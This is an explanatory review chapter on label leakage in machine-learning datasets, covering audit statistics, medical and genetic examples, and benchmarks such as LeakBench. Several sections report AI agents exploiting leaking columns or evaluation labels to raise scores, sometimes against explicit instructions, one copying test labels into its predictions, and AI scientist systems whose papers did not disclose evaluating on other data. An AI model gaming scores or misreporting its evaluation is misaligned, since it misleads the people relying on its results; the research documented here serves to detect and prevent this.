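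Ben Ammar and Karamti then merged the two datasets and trained models on different sets of features. The demographic features were age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and a family history of autism.

| Features | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |
| Demographics without age group | 0.694 |
| Demographics without age or age group | 0.536 |
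| Demographics only, toddlers | 0.615 |
| Demographics only, older group | 0.733 |

The perfect result in the first row suggests that the columns also determine the older group's label exactly, perhaps through a different cutoff. The fall from 1.000 to 0.946 in the second row is harder to explain. If the score is just the sum of the answers, removing it takes away no information, and a logistic regression should be able to recover the sum. Either the models failed to recover it or the score column contains something that the answers don't, so the fall is not a reliable measure of what the score adds.

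Even the 0.766 from demographics is inflated, because the age group shows which dataset a record came from, and about 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with about 30% of the older group. Knowing only the dataset would give an AUROC of 0.61. The patient numbers in Perlich's cancer data had the same fault, but here it remained after the auditors had removed every column used in the labelling rule. Ben Ammar and Karamti recommend reporting results for each source dataset separately.

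The questionnaire answers are available when someone uses the model, but a rule turns them into the label, so no machine learning is needed. Diagnosing illnesses that doctors define by an agreed rule doesn't need it either. The label is only a screening result, and neither dataset records whether a doctor diagnosed autism, so a model that predicts the label perfectly would repeat all of the questionnaire's mistakes.

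### G-AUDIT and attributes outside the inputs

The statistics so far apply to columns that the classifier receives. An image classifier receives only pixels, but the pixels may reveal which clinic or camera produced the image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed a method called G-AUDIT for this situation. It gives each recorded attribute two scores:

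- *Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, with an adjustment for the agreement that chance alone would produce.
- *Detectability* is the mutual information between the attribute's actual value and the value that a model predicts from the input data in cross-validation.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high. If a clinic treats mostly cancer patients but its images look like those from other clinics, a classifier can't use the clinic to predict cancer.

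Detectability can be misleading when the disease changes the input. If older patients have cancer more often and cancer is visible in the image, a model could predict age to some extent by recognising cancer, even if nothing else in the image showed age. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate model for each label, so that all of a model's images have the same diagnosis.

They do not do this when the input data cause the outcome, because doing so could create a false association. For example, injuries and infections can both kill, and the two may be unrelated among all patients. But among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection.

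Their image test used a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with the task of separating malignant from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

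The original height and width rank near the top even though the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions before the test, so the pictures must retain some other trace of their original size. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size and year stand in for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour is moderately detectable, but a classifier would gain nothing here from using it to predict malignancy.

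A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, and the values aren't comparable between datasets. To help interpret them, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark with the same utility as the real attribute, train a classifier on the marked data, and test it on items where the mark always points to the wrong label. For the lesion pictures, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This approximates the worst case, since a real attribute is harder to detect than the artificial mark and its relationship to the label would rarely reverse completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method for images only, used inserted marks to test the audit itself and found that the audit reliably identified even nearly imperceptible marks.

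In tabular data, testing detectability is most useful after deleting a column. For example, if a model can predict a deleted hospital code from the laboratory tests doctors ordered, the classifier can still use the hospital as a cue.

### Treatments and diagnosis codes as hospital data

Drenkow and colleagues also audited a table of 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV data. The task was to predict death using data from the first 24 hours of the stay. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded only that a value, such as the patient's temperature, was missing. Others recorded treatments, including ventilators and the drugs dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin. Some attributes had enough utility that an equally informative artificial attribute could lower an average model's AUROC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

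A drug order or a missing temperature partly reflects what the staff decided. If the model makes its prediction after 24 hours, it can legitimately use an order from the first day. But the order may mainly repeat a doctor's judgment, as with the antibiotics in Epic's sepsis tool.

A hospital can test an alert for this fault by rescoring it on only the predictions it made before treatment began. For example, if 100 patients develop sepsis and the alert identifies 70 of them, but 45 of those alerts came after the first antibiotic order, the sensitivity drops from 70% to 25%. Patients without sepsis need a similar time limit. If the hospital counted false alarms over their whole stay but cut the septic patients' records short, the alert would look worse than it is.

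Diagnosis codes usually date from discharge, so they call for a similar comparison. A code for cardiac arrest may describe the event that killed the patient. The developer can train one model with codes from the current stay and another with codes from earlier stays only, then test both on the same patients. If only the first model predicts deaths well, its score depends on information that did not exist when a doctor would have needed the prediction. Drenkow and colleagues audited a research dataset and did not run either test on a tool in use.

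### When a strong column is a real marker

A column may also predict the label well because it measures the disease. A genetic test that identifies an inherited disorder with near certainty would have almost the same separation rate, NMI and L* as a disease flag that a curator filled in afterwards, because these statistics depend only on how often each value occurs with each label. An auditor who deleted every column above a threshold would sometimes delete the best legitimate evidence.

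Galal concedes that a legitimate feature could be pure if the classes really are separable. Drenkow and colleagues write that an attribute with high utility and detectability is useful if it is causally relevant to the task, and that judging causal relevance takes domain expertise.

Galal's evidence is stronger than a high score alone because he had a specific explanation to test. Both spellings mean that a protocol was absent, so the difference between them can't reflect anything about an attack. Few columns allow such a clear test. For a disease flag or a drug order, an auditor has to find out who filled in the column and when.

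In DS2OS, Chakravorty and Elsayed removed *accessedNodeAddress*, with an L* of 0.335, and kept *destinationServiceAddress*, with 0.333. The scores were too close to decide between the columns, so they chose by meaning. They regard the first as an identifier and the second as part of how traffic normally moves. Removing the second as well changed the F1 of the tree-based models by less than 0.001 but lowered that of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 0.046, so keeping the column made little difference to most of their models.

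These statistics are best used to decide which columns to examine first. A high value is a reason to trace a column to its source, but it doesn't prove that the column leaks. Columns with low values can also leak, as *operation* and *http.request.method* show.

### A survey of known failures

Audits of individual datasets can't show how common leakage is. The broadest collection of known cases is the survey by Kapoor and Narayanan. Their 2023 article combined 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, they had extended the list on their website to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

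Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, including the use of illegitimate features. They divided their other two main categories into subtypes but not this one, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task. Seven of the 41 entries on the website list illegitimate features. Those seven cover 228 affected studies, 156 of them from a single review of research on law. Five of the seven also list other faults without giving a number for each, so the count for illegitimate features alone could be much lower.

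Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published analyses that predict civil war. They reviewed 12 papers and found leakage in four, all of which had claimed that complex models greatly outperform logistic regression. One of the four had used proxies for the outcome as features. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. None of the errors was visible in the papers' text, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to examine the code and data.

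The 648 studies can't be turned into a rate because nobody has counted how many comparable studies have been published. Many entries in the list don't give the number of studies the reviewers examined. Among those that do, the affected share ranges from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in one of satellite imaging. Averaging these shares would be misleading because the list includes only papers that reported problems, so a review that found no leakage would not appear on it.

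Other gaps make the count too low. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Fields also use different names for the same errors, which makes the relevant reviews hard to find. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of studies from a defined field, with access to each study's code and data.

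## Experiments with AI agents that choose their own features

In the datasets so far, people chose which columns a classifier would receive. A developer can also leave that choice to software, either a search routine that tries combinations of columns or an *agent*, a language model that writes and runs code and uses the output to choose its next step. Both usually evaluate each attempt by one number, the score on a *validation set*, which is held-out data used to guide choices during development.

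### What the validation score rewards

An agent that builds features repeatedly proposes a new column or a transformation of an old one, retrains the model, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes several such systems and calls them fragile. For example, an agent might combine unrelated variables in a way that raises training accuracy but fails on held-out data. A validation score reveals that mistake but not a leaking column, which raises the score on held-out rows too.

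Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the score by chance, as in Roth's experiments. Nested cross-validation corrects for this but does not remove the leak.

Agents have an advantage over a search routine because they can read column names and draw on knowledge of the subject. In one of the survey's examples, a system called LLM-FE identified cholesterol as a predictor of heart disease and gave a medical reason for taking its logarithm. An agent with that much medical knowledge should also be able to recognize that a patient's length of stay is unknown on the day of admission, but it may still use that column if doing so raises the score.

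Agents can also create leaks that were not in the table. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning programs written by language models, includes an example in which the target was a pressure measured repeatedly during a breath. The agent computed features from the pressure at neighbouring moments, so it was using the target column itself. The program crashed on the validation data, which lacked that column. Had the column been there, the program would have run and probably scored very well.

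### The hospital-death task

Bao and colleagues built LeakBench to observe which columns an agent chooses when some of them leak. It has three datasets, and the task in each is to predict whether an adult patient will die during a hospital stay.

| Dataset | Admissions | Share who died | Prediction time | Leaking columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | computer-generated | about 8% | admission | later complications, procedures, length of stay |
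| MIMIC-IV | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | laboratory results from the whole stay, procedures, length of stay |
| Records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | admission | secondary diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

The Chinese records mark whether the patient had each diagnosis on arrival, so they show directly which diagnoses came too late. MIMIC-IV has no such mark, so the researchers relied on the timing of each field. For the synthetic data, they generated the leaking columns from the outcome. They tuned the strength of the leak to match their separate study of real hospital deaths, in which adding all the leaking columns raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444.

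An agent submits a list of features, a choice of model and an evaluation method, and LeakBench runs six checks on the submission. The submission fails outright if the same patient appears in both the training and test data, or if a feature does not exist yet at prediction time. The other four checks cover whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, whether results are reported by hospital, how patients with unfamiliar codes are handled, and whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one. If a submission leaks, LeakBench refits the same model without the leaking features, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the leak.

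The checks follow published guidance on clinical prediction, but Bao and colleagues chose the numerical thresholds themselves, and no outside experts have validated the rules. Clinicians also have not independently confirmed which columns in the two real datasets are available at prediction time. This lack of outside review hardly matters for length of stay, which nobody can know in advance, but it matters more for the four non-fatal checks, where a different threshold could change the result.

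### A search that contains no language model

The simplest agent in LeakBench is a fixed routine called *greedy forward selection*. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the column that raises the validation AUROC most, until no column raises it enough. Bao and colleagues ran it on ten versions of the synthetic data, and it selected all three leaking columns every time. Its AUPRC was 0.466 with those columns and 0.291 without them. It also selected leaking columns in MIMIC-IV and the Chinese records.

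The routine did not go straight for the leaks, though. The first one entered at step 2.8 on average. The synthetic table appears to have seven feature columns, three of them leaking. If the routine had added columns in random order, the first leak would have entered on average at step

(7 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 2

The routine often picked legitimate columns first, then added the leaks because they raised the score further and no rule excluded them. Renaming the columns made no difference because the routine never reads their names.

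### Why AUPRC shows the leak more clearly than AUROC

On the synthetic data, a naive baseline had an AUPRC of 0.45 with the leaking columns and 0.27 without them. Among the agents on this task, the corresponding difference in AUROC was only about 0.06. In MIMIC-IV, the leak added 0.38 to the AUPRC but just 0.07 to the AUROC.

This happens because deaths are rare. Each patient who died contributes to the AUROC the share of survivors with lower scores. Suppose 5% of survivors score higher than one patient who died, and a leaking column reduces that share to 1%. The patient's contribution rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

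AUPRC depends on precision. If a share p of all patients die, and an alarm finds a share TPR of the deaths while also going off for a share FPR of the survivors, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If a fraction p = 2% of patients die and an alarm finds half of the deaths, its precision is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.049), or 17%, when 5% of survivors also trigger it. When only 1% of survivors do, precision is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0098), or 51%. This improvement adds 0.04 to the AUROC and triples the precision. If half of all patients died, it would raise precision only from 91% to 98%.

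This makes AUPRC the better measure for comparing a model with its leak-free version, but not a safer objective. Bao and colleagues repeated the forward selection with AUPRC as the objective. The routine again chose every leaking column in all ten versions, and the first one entered at step 2.6 on average, instead of 2.8. An agent given only the score of 0.45 cannot infer that the leak-free score is 0.27.

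### Language-model agents with and without an instruction

In August 2026, Bao and colleagues tested two older language models, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o, as agents that could inspect the synthetic data with Python before choosing features. They ran each model ten times in each of four conditions, and each condition added something to the previous one. In September, they repeated conditions A and B with newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the agent used a leaking column.

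| Condition | DeepSeek-chat (August) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek Flash (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: maximise AUROC, no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: also predict at admission and use nothing recorded later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: also a warning that a program will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| D: also feedback from that program and a chance to revise | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

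All four models used leaky features in every run of condition A. The objective was mainly at fault, because the prompt gave no prediction time and the agents had to guess which columns were off limits.

Bao and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Fable 5.1 in a separate chat session, in a folder that contained only the data and the instructions. The model did not leak in any of its three runs under condition A or three under condition B. It first confirmed that the leaking columns raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they would not exist at admission. With only three runs per condition, a true leak rate as high as 71% would still be compatible with no leaks. A Claude model had leaked in all four unconstrained runs of an earlier manual test, but that test presented the task differently, so the two results don't show that the model improved.

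Condition B tests whether an agent breaks an explicit instruction, and its results differ sharply between August and September. A fall from nine leaking runs to none is very unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0001), while a fall from four to none could be (p ≈ 0.09). The models changed between the two months, but the September agents could also take eight steps instead of five, and the API settings were different. Zero leaking runs out of ten is consistent with a true rate of up to 31%.

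The August figures are also harder to trust because the raw trajectories, the step-by-step records of prompts, program output and answers, are missing. Only summary counts remain, so nobody can check which answers the software failed to read. When LeakBench can't read an answer, it substitutes a submission with every feature, which leaks automatically. Bao and colleagues could identify these cases in the September logs and left them out of the leak counts. The first September batch with DeepSeek still had the five-step limit, and 9 of its 20 answers were unreadable. None of the eight readable answers under condition B leaked. If the August counts include substituted submissions, the figure of nine out of ten is too high.

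Even a real breach of the instruction would not reveal a motive, and Bao and colleagues do not attribute one. The instruction names no columns, so an agent has to work out when the hospital recorded each one and might get this wrong. A small test with Qwen2.5 14B, run on the researchers' own computers, suggests that column names help with this. Under condition A, the model leaked in three of five runs with the original names. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes or misleading labels, all five readable submissions leaked, but another five runs failed.

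Chen and colleagues also found that a clear instruction was effective. When they compared prompts, an outright ban nearly eliminated the exploitation of evaluation labels. With a milder reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test set, nine of 12 runs still exploited them. In one run with this reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its predictions.

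Chen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment without the ban, in which agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs. Agents that did better on hidden data tended to exploit the labels more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Greater skill therefore doesn't seem to prevent exploitation when the prompt omits the ban. The September results under condition A support the same conclusion.

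Bao and colleagues did not send patient records to outside companies, so the LeakBench results for commercial models all come from synthetic data, and those for language models on real records come from small local models. In the Chinese data, a single run with Qwen2.5 14B had an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking columns. The model dropped those columns when told to predict at admission. Since all three datasets concern hospital deaths, the results may not carry over to tasks such as variant classification, where a column name like "consensus score" does not show when or how the label influenced it.

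### What kind of feedback removes the leak

Condition D gave agents the audit results and let them revise their submissions. To find out how much information an agent needs, Bao and colleagues tested four levels of feedback with Qwen2.5 14B on the same leaking submissions, with three runs for each. The leak remained in every run when they asked the model to try again without feedback or told it only that it had failed. Stating the rule about prediction time without naming any columns removed the leak in all three runs after one round of revision, and so did naming the columns.

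The average AUPRC after revision was 0.261 when the feedback named the columns and 0.226 when it gave only the rule. The scores differed because, in two of the three runs, the agent given only the rule also removed some legitimate features. In the third run, both kinds of feedback gave the same result.

A fixed program without a language model also removed the leak in all ten versions of the synthetic data, with an AUPRC of 0.277. It dropped every flagged column and refitted the classifier. Bao and colleagues accept that the agent's revisions add nothing essential on this task. They suggest that an agent might be useful for faults that a fixed rule can't express, but they did not test this with current models.

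Both methods depend on the audit program having correct information about when each column becomes available. When Bao and colleagues deliberately made the program miss some leaks, those leaks stayed in the repaired model.

### Leakage and selection in AI scientist systems

An *AI scientist* is a set of agents that carries out a research project from idea to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to build classifiers for sequences of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule sorted into "accept" and "reject". The researchers invented the task so that the language models could not have seen it before.

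To detect leakage, the researchers flipped a random 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. If a fraction q of the labels is flipped, a classifier that applies the true rule has an expected accuracy of 1 − q, and no classifier without access to the flipped labels can have a higher one. Accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, is therefore a sign that test labels reached the model.

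Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% maximum once, with a score of 71%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, including three scores of 100%. The researchers read the code and found no case of either system training on test labels. The high scores came from runs in which a system had evaluated its classifier on part of the data or on new data it had generated. Some of the final papers did not mention this, so a reader would have taken their scores for results on the original test set.

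The test would catch a model that copies the flipped labels, but it would miss one that reads the disease flag in the genetics example. Curators would have filled in the flag before anyone flipped a label, so a classifier that reads a perfect flag would score exactly 1 − q, the same as one that learned the true rule. The shape sequences also contain no annotation fields, so the absence of leakage in these 40 runs is weak evidence of how the systems would behave with a curated database.

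The results on selection are less reassuring. Both systems try several experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test performance. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. If the step did not use the test scores, its choices would stay the same.

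| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. A researcher who saw a good validation score next to a terrible test score might also hesitate to choose that experiment. But once the test score influences the choice, it is no longer an independent estimate of performance. Hiding the test set from the scoring step would solve this problem, but it would not stop a classifier from relying on an annotation field.

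Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect such faults. For each of four faults, the model examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Because neither system had leaked on its own, they created the leakage cases by editing the code so that the training set included the test set. Given only the finished paper, the model correctly classified 45.5% of the 200 projects in the leakage test, slightly worse than guessing. Given the code and logs as well, it classified 80% correctly but raised a false alarm on 22% of the clean projects. A leaking column might be harder to spot than test rows in the training set, because the code that loads it can look normal.

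### Screening tasks with predictors that take no measurements

LeakBench leaves the leaking columns in the data and records what agents do with them. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) instead removes such shortcuts from six tasks based on published laboratory experiments before testing agents on them. An agent orders a limited number of measurements over several rounds, then submits a program that ranks designs it has not measured, such as protein variants or catalysts. It passes if it has found enough good designs and its program ranks the unmeasured designs well enough.

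The benchmark is supposed to reward learning from measurements, so Wen and Liu also tested predictors that request no measurements. Each of these had to fail the ranking test on the released data. An agent that does nothing had to score zero, and a reference solution had to pass. These checks cover the task as a whole, whereas the audit statistics described earlier cover one column at a time.

The screening exposed several shortcuts. In a task on protein sensors for lead, the original researchers had used a model to choose which variants to make in later rounds. Ranking these later variants only by their number of changes scored 0.729, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Wen and Liu therefore took the test variants from the first round, before any model had influenced the choice.

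In a task on nucleases, enzymes that break down DNA, they withheld two published columns because each was "close to an answer key". One gave the round in which the researchers designed each variant, and the other named the variant's group. Neither column describes how active the enzyme is, but later rounds concentrated on promising variants, and the share of successful variants ranged from 0.5% in one group to 76% in another. The columns leaked information much as the patient numbers did in Perlich's cancer data.

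Some shortcuts survived the screening. Wen and Liu split the lead-sensor data in 30 ways, and in two of those splits a strategy based only on the catalogue of variants passed both tests. In a chemistry task, the screening result depended on which measurements the agent received at the start. With three alternative starting sets, a predictor that ordered nothing, or a strategy that ignored its results, did about as well as the reference solution.

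Ten combinations of agent and language model then attempted the six tasks, and 51 of 180 attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 72% of its attempts. The original measurements are public, so a model may have memorised some of them, a risk Wen and Liu acknowledge. Asking the same agents for a ranking without letting them request any measurements would help show how much prior knowledge they had.

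## Checking where a field came from

Single-column statistics show an auditor where to look first, but they can be the same for a disease flag and a genuine genetic marker. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a *provenance check*, which traces each field to its source and tests whether the label influenced it.

Developers often check where a field came from only when a score seems too good. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, describes early models with implausibly perfect performance. The researchers then found two administrative columns that dated from after the outcome, removed them and rebuilt the pipeline. Weaker leaks, like those in the ovarian cancer test in *bioLeak*, don't produce such suspicious scores, so checking every column before training is safer.

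### Five questions about each column

1. Who or what wrote the value?
2. When did they write it, and has anyone changed it since?
3. Which inputs did they use?
4. Did the writer know the label, or use something that depended on it?
5. Will the value exist at prediction time, with the same meaning as in training?

A field can be available at prediction time even though its training values depend on the label. For example, a radiologist grading old scans for a study may already know which patients developed cancer. New patients will have graded scans too, but the grades in the training data may lean towards the known outcome. PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*, a systematic review that used the tool, reviewers consider whether predictors are available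 at the intended time and whether researchers assessed them without inappropriate knowledge of the outcome.

The next table applies the questions to four columns that a developer might find in a table of genetic variants.

| | Conservation score | Disease flag | Earlier predictor's score | "Risk score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | A program that compares species | A curator | A program trained on the same database | Unknown |
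| Time | Any time | After the review | Any time after training | Unknown |
| Inputs | DNA or protein sequences | The curator's verdict | Variant features and past verdicts | Unknown |
| Did the writer know the label? | No | Yes | Yes, for its training variants | Unknown |
| Does it exist for an unreviewed variant? | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Verdict | Keep | Remove | Keep only after removing the overlap | Reject until someone documents it |

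The conservation score passes because a program can calculate it for any variant without a curator's verdict, but the score may still have influenced the label. *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* describes software that applies the ACMG guidelines automatically. The software's rule for computational evidence combines the conservation scores phyloP and GERP with REVEL and other predictors. If the labels came from this software, part of a phyloP-based classifier's agreement with them would be circular, as it would be if curators had consulted predictors. The score is still a legitimate input because it means the same thing for variants that nobody has reviewed.

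The choice of labels can also change this conclusion. Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2024) note in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* that researchers have occasionally used variants found in other primates as "benign" examples. If the conservation program compared the same primates, it has already counted those variants as tolerated, so the column would depend on the source of the benign labels.

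The disease flag fails because the curator knew the verdict when filling it in, and because the flag means nothing for unreviewed variants.

An earlier predictor's score is the hardest field to check, because it may mix real predictions with stored classifications. MutationTaster has one output class for variants it predicts to be disease-causing and another, "disease-causing automatic", for variants already known to be harmful. *The population frequency of predicted pathogenic variants*, a study of kidney and liver cysts, counted both classes as disease-causing. That is reasonable for estimating how common harmful variants are, but in a classifier's training table it would merge a database tag and a prediction in one field. *How good are pathogenicity predictors in detecting benign variants?* left out automatic classifications of this kind because they are annotations of known data, not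 predictions.

Nobody can answer any of the questions for the "risk score". It might be a sensible summary of measurements, or it might include the disease flag. The developer can look for the person or code that produced it and apply the check to its inputs. Until then, rejecting the column is the only safe choice.

### The availability rule for derived features

A derived feature is a column that a program computes from other columns. Bao and colleagues built a rule for such features into LeakBench. Each original column j gets an availability of 1 if its value exists by the prediction time, and 0 otherwise:

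A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, otherwise 0

A derived feature gets the lowest availability among its sources:

A_derived = min(A_1, A_2, …, A_k)

Suppose a hospital computes a severity index from a patient's age, a diagnosis present on arrival and the length of stay. At admission, the age and diagnosis are available and score 1, but the length of stay is unknown and scores 0, so the index also scores 0. This is true however little weight the length of stay has in the formula, because nobody can calculate the index without it. Removing the length of stay from the formula creates a new feature that passes.

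A feature with no declared sources also gets 0. Otherwise, an agent could pass the check by leaving out a feature's sources. In an early test, a Claude model used a leaking variable to build new columns of counts, and the check rejected them because they had no declared source.

LeakBench's check made no mistakes on 90 test submissions, including some with leaks hidden in composite features. Bao and colleagues constructed those submissions themselves and knew every column's availability. The result shows that the program applies the rule correctly, but not that a hospital's own records would be accurate enough for the check to work.

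*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* enforces the same condition with time stamps. For each student i and group of features g, its procedure records the latest time stamp among all the records r that the program read:

T_i,g = max τ(r)

If T_i,g is later than the cutoff t, the run stops. All the sources are available by the cutoff exactly when the latest one is, so this test agrees with the minimum rule whenever the time stamps are right. Its advantage is that it covers the records the program actually used, whatever the developer declared.

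Both versions deal only with time. REVEL can score a new variant at any time, so its availability is 1 even if its training data included that variant. A developer can handle this by giving each source a second mark, which is 1 if whoever produced the source worked without the labels and 0 otherwise. A derived feature again takes the minimum of its sources' marks. Livesey and Marsh used much the same logic to class CADD as clinically trained.

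The trace also has to follow links between tables. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models that make predictions from several linked tables. The researchers planted 20 columns derived from the answer: 14 in the main table, three in a table linked directly to it and three in a table two links away. A developer who inspected only the main table would have missed the last six. Their program ignored links time-stamped at or after the prediction time, so a column in another table could affect a prediction only if a path of earlier links led to it and the program sampled that path.

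### Why a list of forbidden names fails

Searching for suspicious column names takes much less work than tracing each column, but it can miss leaks that tracing finds. Bao and colleagues tested a filter that used a list of forbidden names on ten versions of their synthetic data. With the original names, it detected the leaking columns in all ten. They then renamed the columns without changing any values. One scheme used meaningless codes, and another used names that sounded like information from admission, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. The filter detected nothing under either scheme, while the provenance check still found a leak in all ten versions.

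The filter also missed a leak inside a computed feature called "composite_risk". The provenance check rejected this feature whether its sources were declared or missing.

Column names can be misleading in ordinary data too. Removing every column with "ClinVar" in its name from Muneeb and Ascher's table would leave REVEL and MetaRNN, although both may contain ClinVar verdicts. Filtering by name can also remove legitimate evidence. A column called "diagnosis" may hold a diagnosis from an earlier visit, which a doctor can use to predict what will happen during the current one.

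Checking a field's values as well as its name helps only partly. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, some text columns had a revealing name and meaningless codes as values, while others had a meaningless name and values that described the class in words. A third kind of column held a number computed from the answer. A search for telltale words would find the first two kinds at best.

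### Tests that keep answers out of the inputs

A provenance check covers the data as they arrive. The program that then loads, joins and transforms them can still leak the answers into the inputs by mistake. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) describes three safeguards against this. Its benchmark contains 494 pairs of database code and a written description of that code, and language models must judge whether each description has a defect.

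The original record identifiers revealed the labels by marking clean records as clean and naming the exact type of defect in the others. Grynets and colleagues replaced each identifier with a *hash*, a short code computed from other data, in this case the inputs that the model was allowed to see. The hash therefore could not add information about the label. They also stopped sending identifiers to the models.

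Hashing an identifier removes its meaning but leaves the rest of the record unchanged. In Perlich's cancer data, hashing would have hidden the ranges of patient numbers but not the scanners' grey levels, which may also have indicated the location. The order of the rows can also reveal the labels if the file lists all the positives first. If a developer hashes the label itself by mistake, a classifier can still use it, because every positive gets one code and every negative another.

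The second safeguard is a *marker* test. The program fills every answer cell in a copy of the data with a unique string. It then runs the pipeline and searches the requests to the model, the logs and the output tables for those strings. If one appears, the developer knows which answer cell leaked.

An exact search misses a marker that has changed on the way. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses a marker to find out whether a model has seen private test questions, therefore searches in two stages. The first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. The second slides a window of the marker's length along the text and calculates the similarity between the window w and the marker t:

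similarity = 1 − lev(w, t) / max(|w|, |t|)

Here lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The marker has 28 characters, so a copy with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/28 = 0.96. A copy that breaks off after 20 characters scores 1 − 8/28 = 0.71. A lower threshold detects more damaged copies but also produces more false alarms.

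Even a fuzzy search can't find an answer that the pipeline has converted into another form. For example, if the pipeline replaces each category with the average label of its examples, no text remains to match.

The third safeguard catches many of these cases. The program rewrites all the labels, runs the pipeline again and compares the model's inputs byte by byte with those from the first run. If any input differs, it depended on the labels. A column of category averages would change, so it would fail the test.

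This test compares two sets of inputs, so it needs no statistics and works on a single row. It differs from shuffling the labels and retraining, which looks for a high score. For a classifier that learns from labels, the developer should compare the feature columns rather than the predictions, because new training labels are supposed to change the predictions.

Grynets and colleagues also required the models' outputs to stay identical. With live language models, that condition could fail by chance, so identical inputs are the more reliable criterion. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, GPT-4o's verdicts on 6 of 247 records differed between three runs with unchanged labels.

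None of the three safeguards can catch a feature that already contained the label when the data arrived. Suppose a table has a curated label and a disease flag that encodes the same information. A marker placed in the label column never reaches the flag, so searching the inputs for the marker finds nothing. Rewriting the labels doesn't change the flag either, so the inputs stay identical. The pipeline passes both tests even though the inputs include the curator's label in every row.

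In a real example from the same benchmark, Grynets and colleagues had created many of the defects by deleting information, which made the faulty descriptions shorter. A rule that used only length had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on held-out records, compared with 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89 for the three language models. Length was a property of a permitted input, so no safeguard could flag it. The researchers discovered the problem by testing a deliberately crude rule. For one group of records, the list of permitted defect categories also contained the terms that a model had to find.

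### Tracing an earlier predictor's training data

For a predictor output, the provenance check has to go back to the items from which the earlier predictor learned. This takes four steps:

1. Record the predictor's exact version and list any other predictors among its inputs.
2. Obtain the training items for every program on the list that learned from labels.
3. Convert all of them to one naming system. One program may list a change in the DNA and another the resulting change in the protein, and several DNA changes can produce the same protein change.
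4. Remove the matching items from the new classifier's training set as well as its test set.

If developers clean only the test set, the score will be accurate, but the new classifier will still give the old predictor too much weight, as in the earlier calculation with 80% overlap. Training on the remaining 20% of items would correct this.

Livesey and colleagues recommend excluding from the test both exact matches to training variants and other variants at the same positions. They say it is safest to exclude every gene used in training, along with related genes. They also want developers to publish their training variants in full, in the same format as their scores. Naming ClinVar as the source isn't enough, because the database keeps changing and different programs convert its entries differently.

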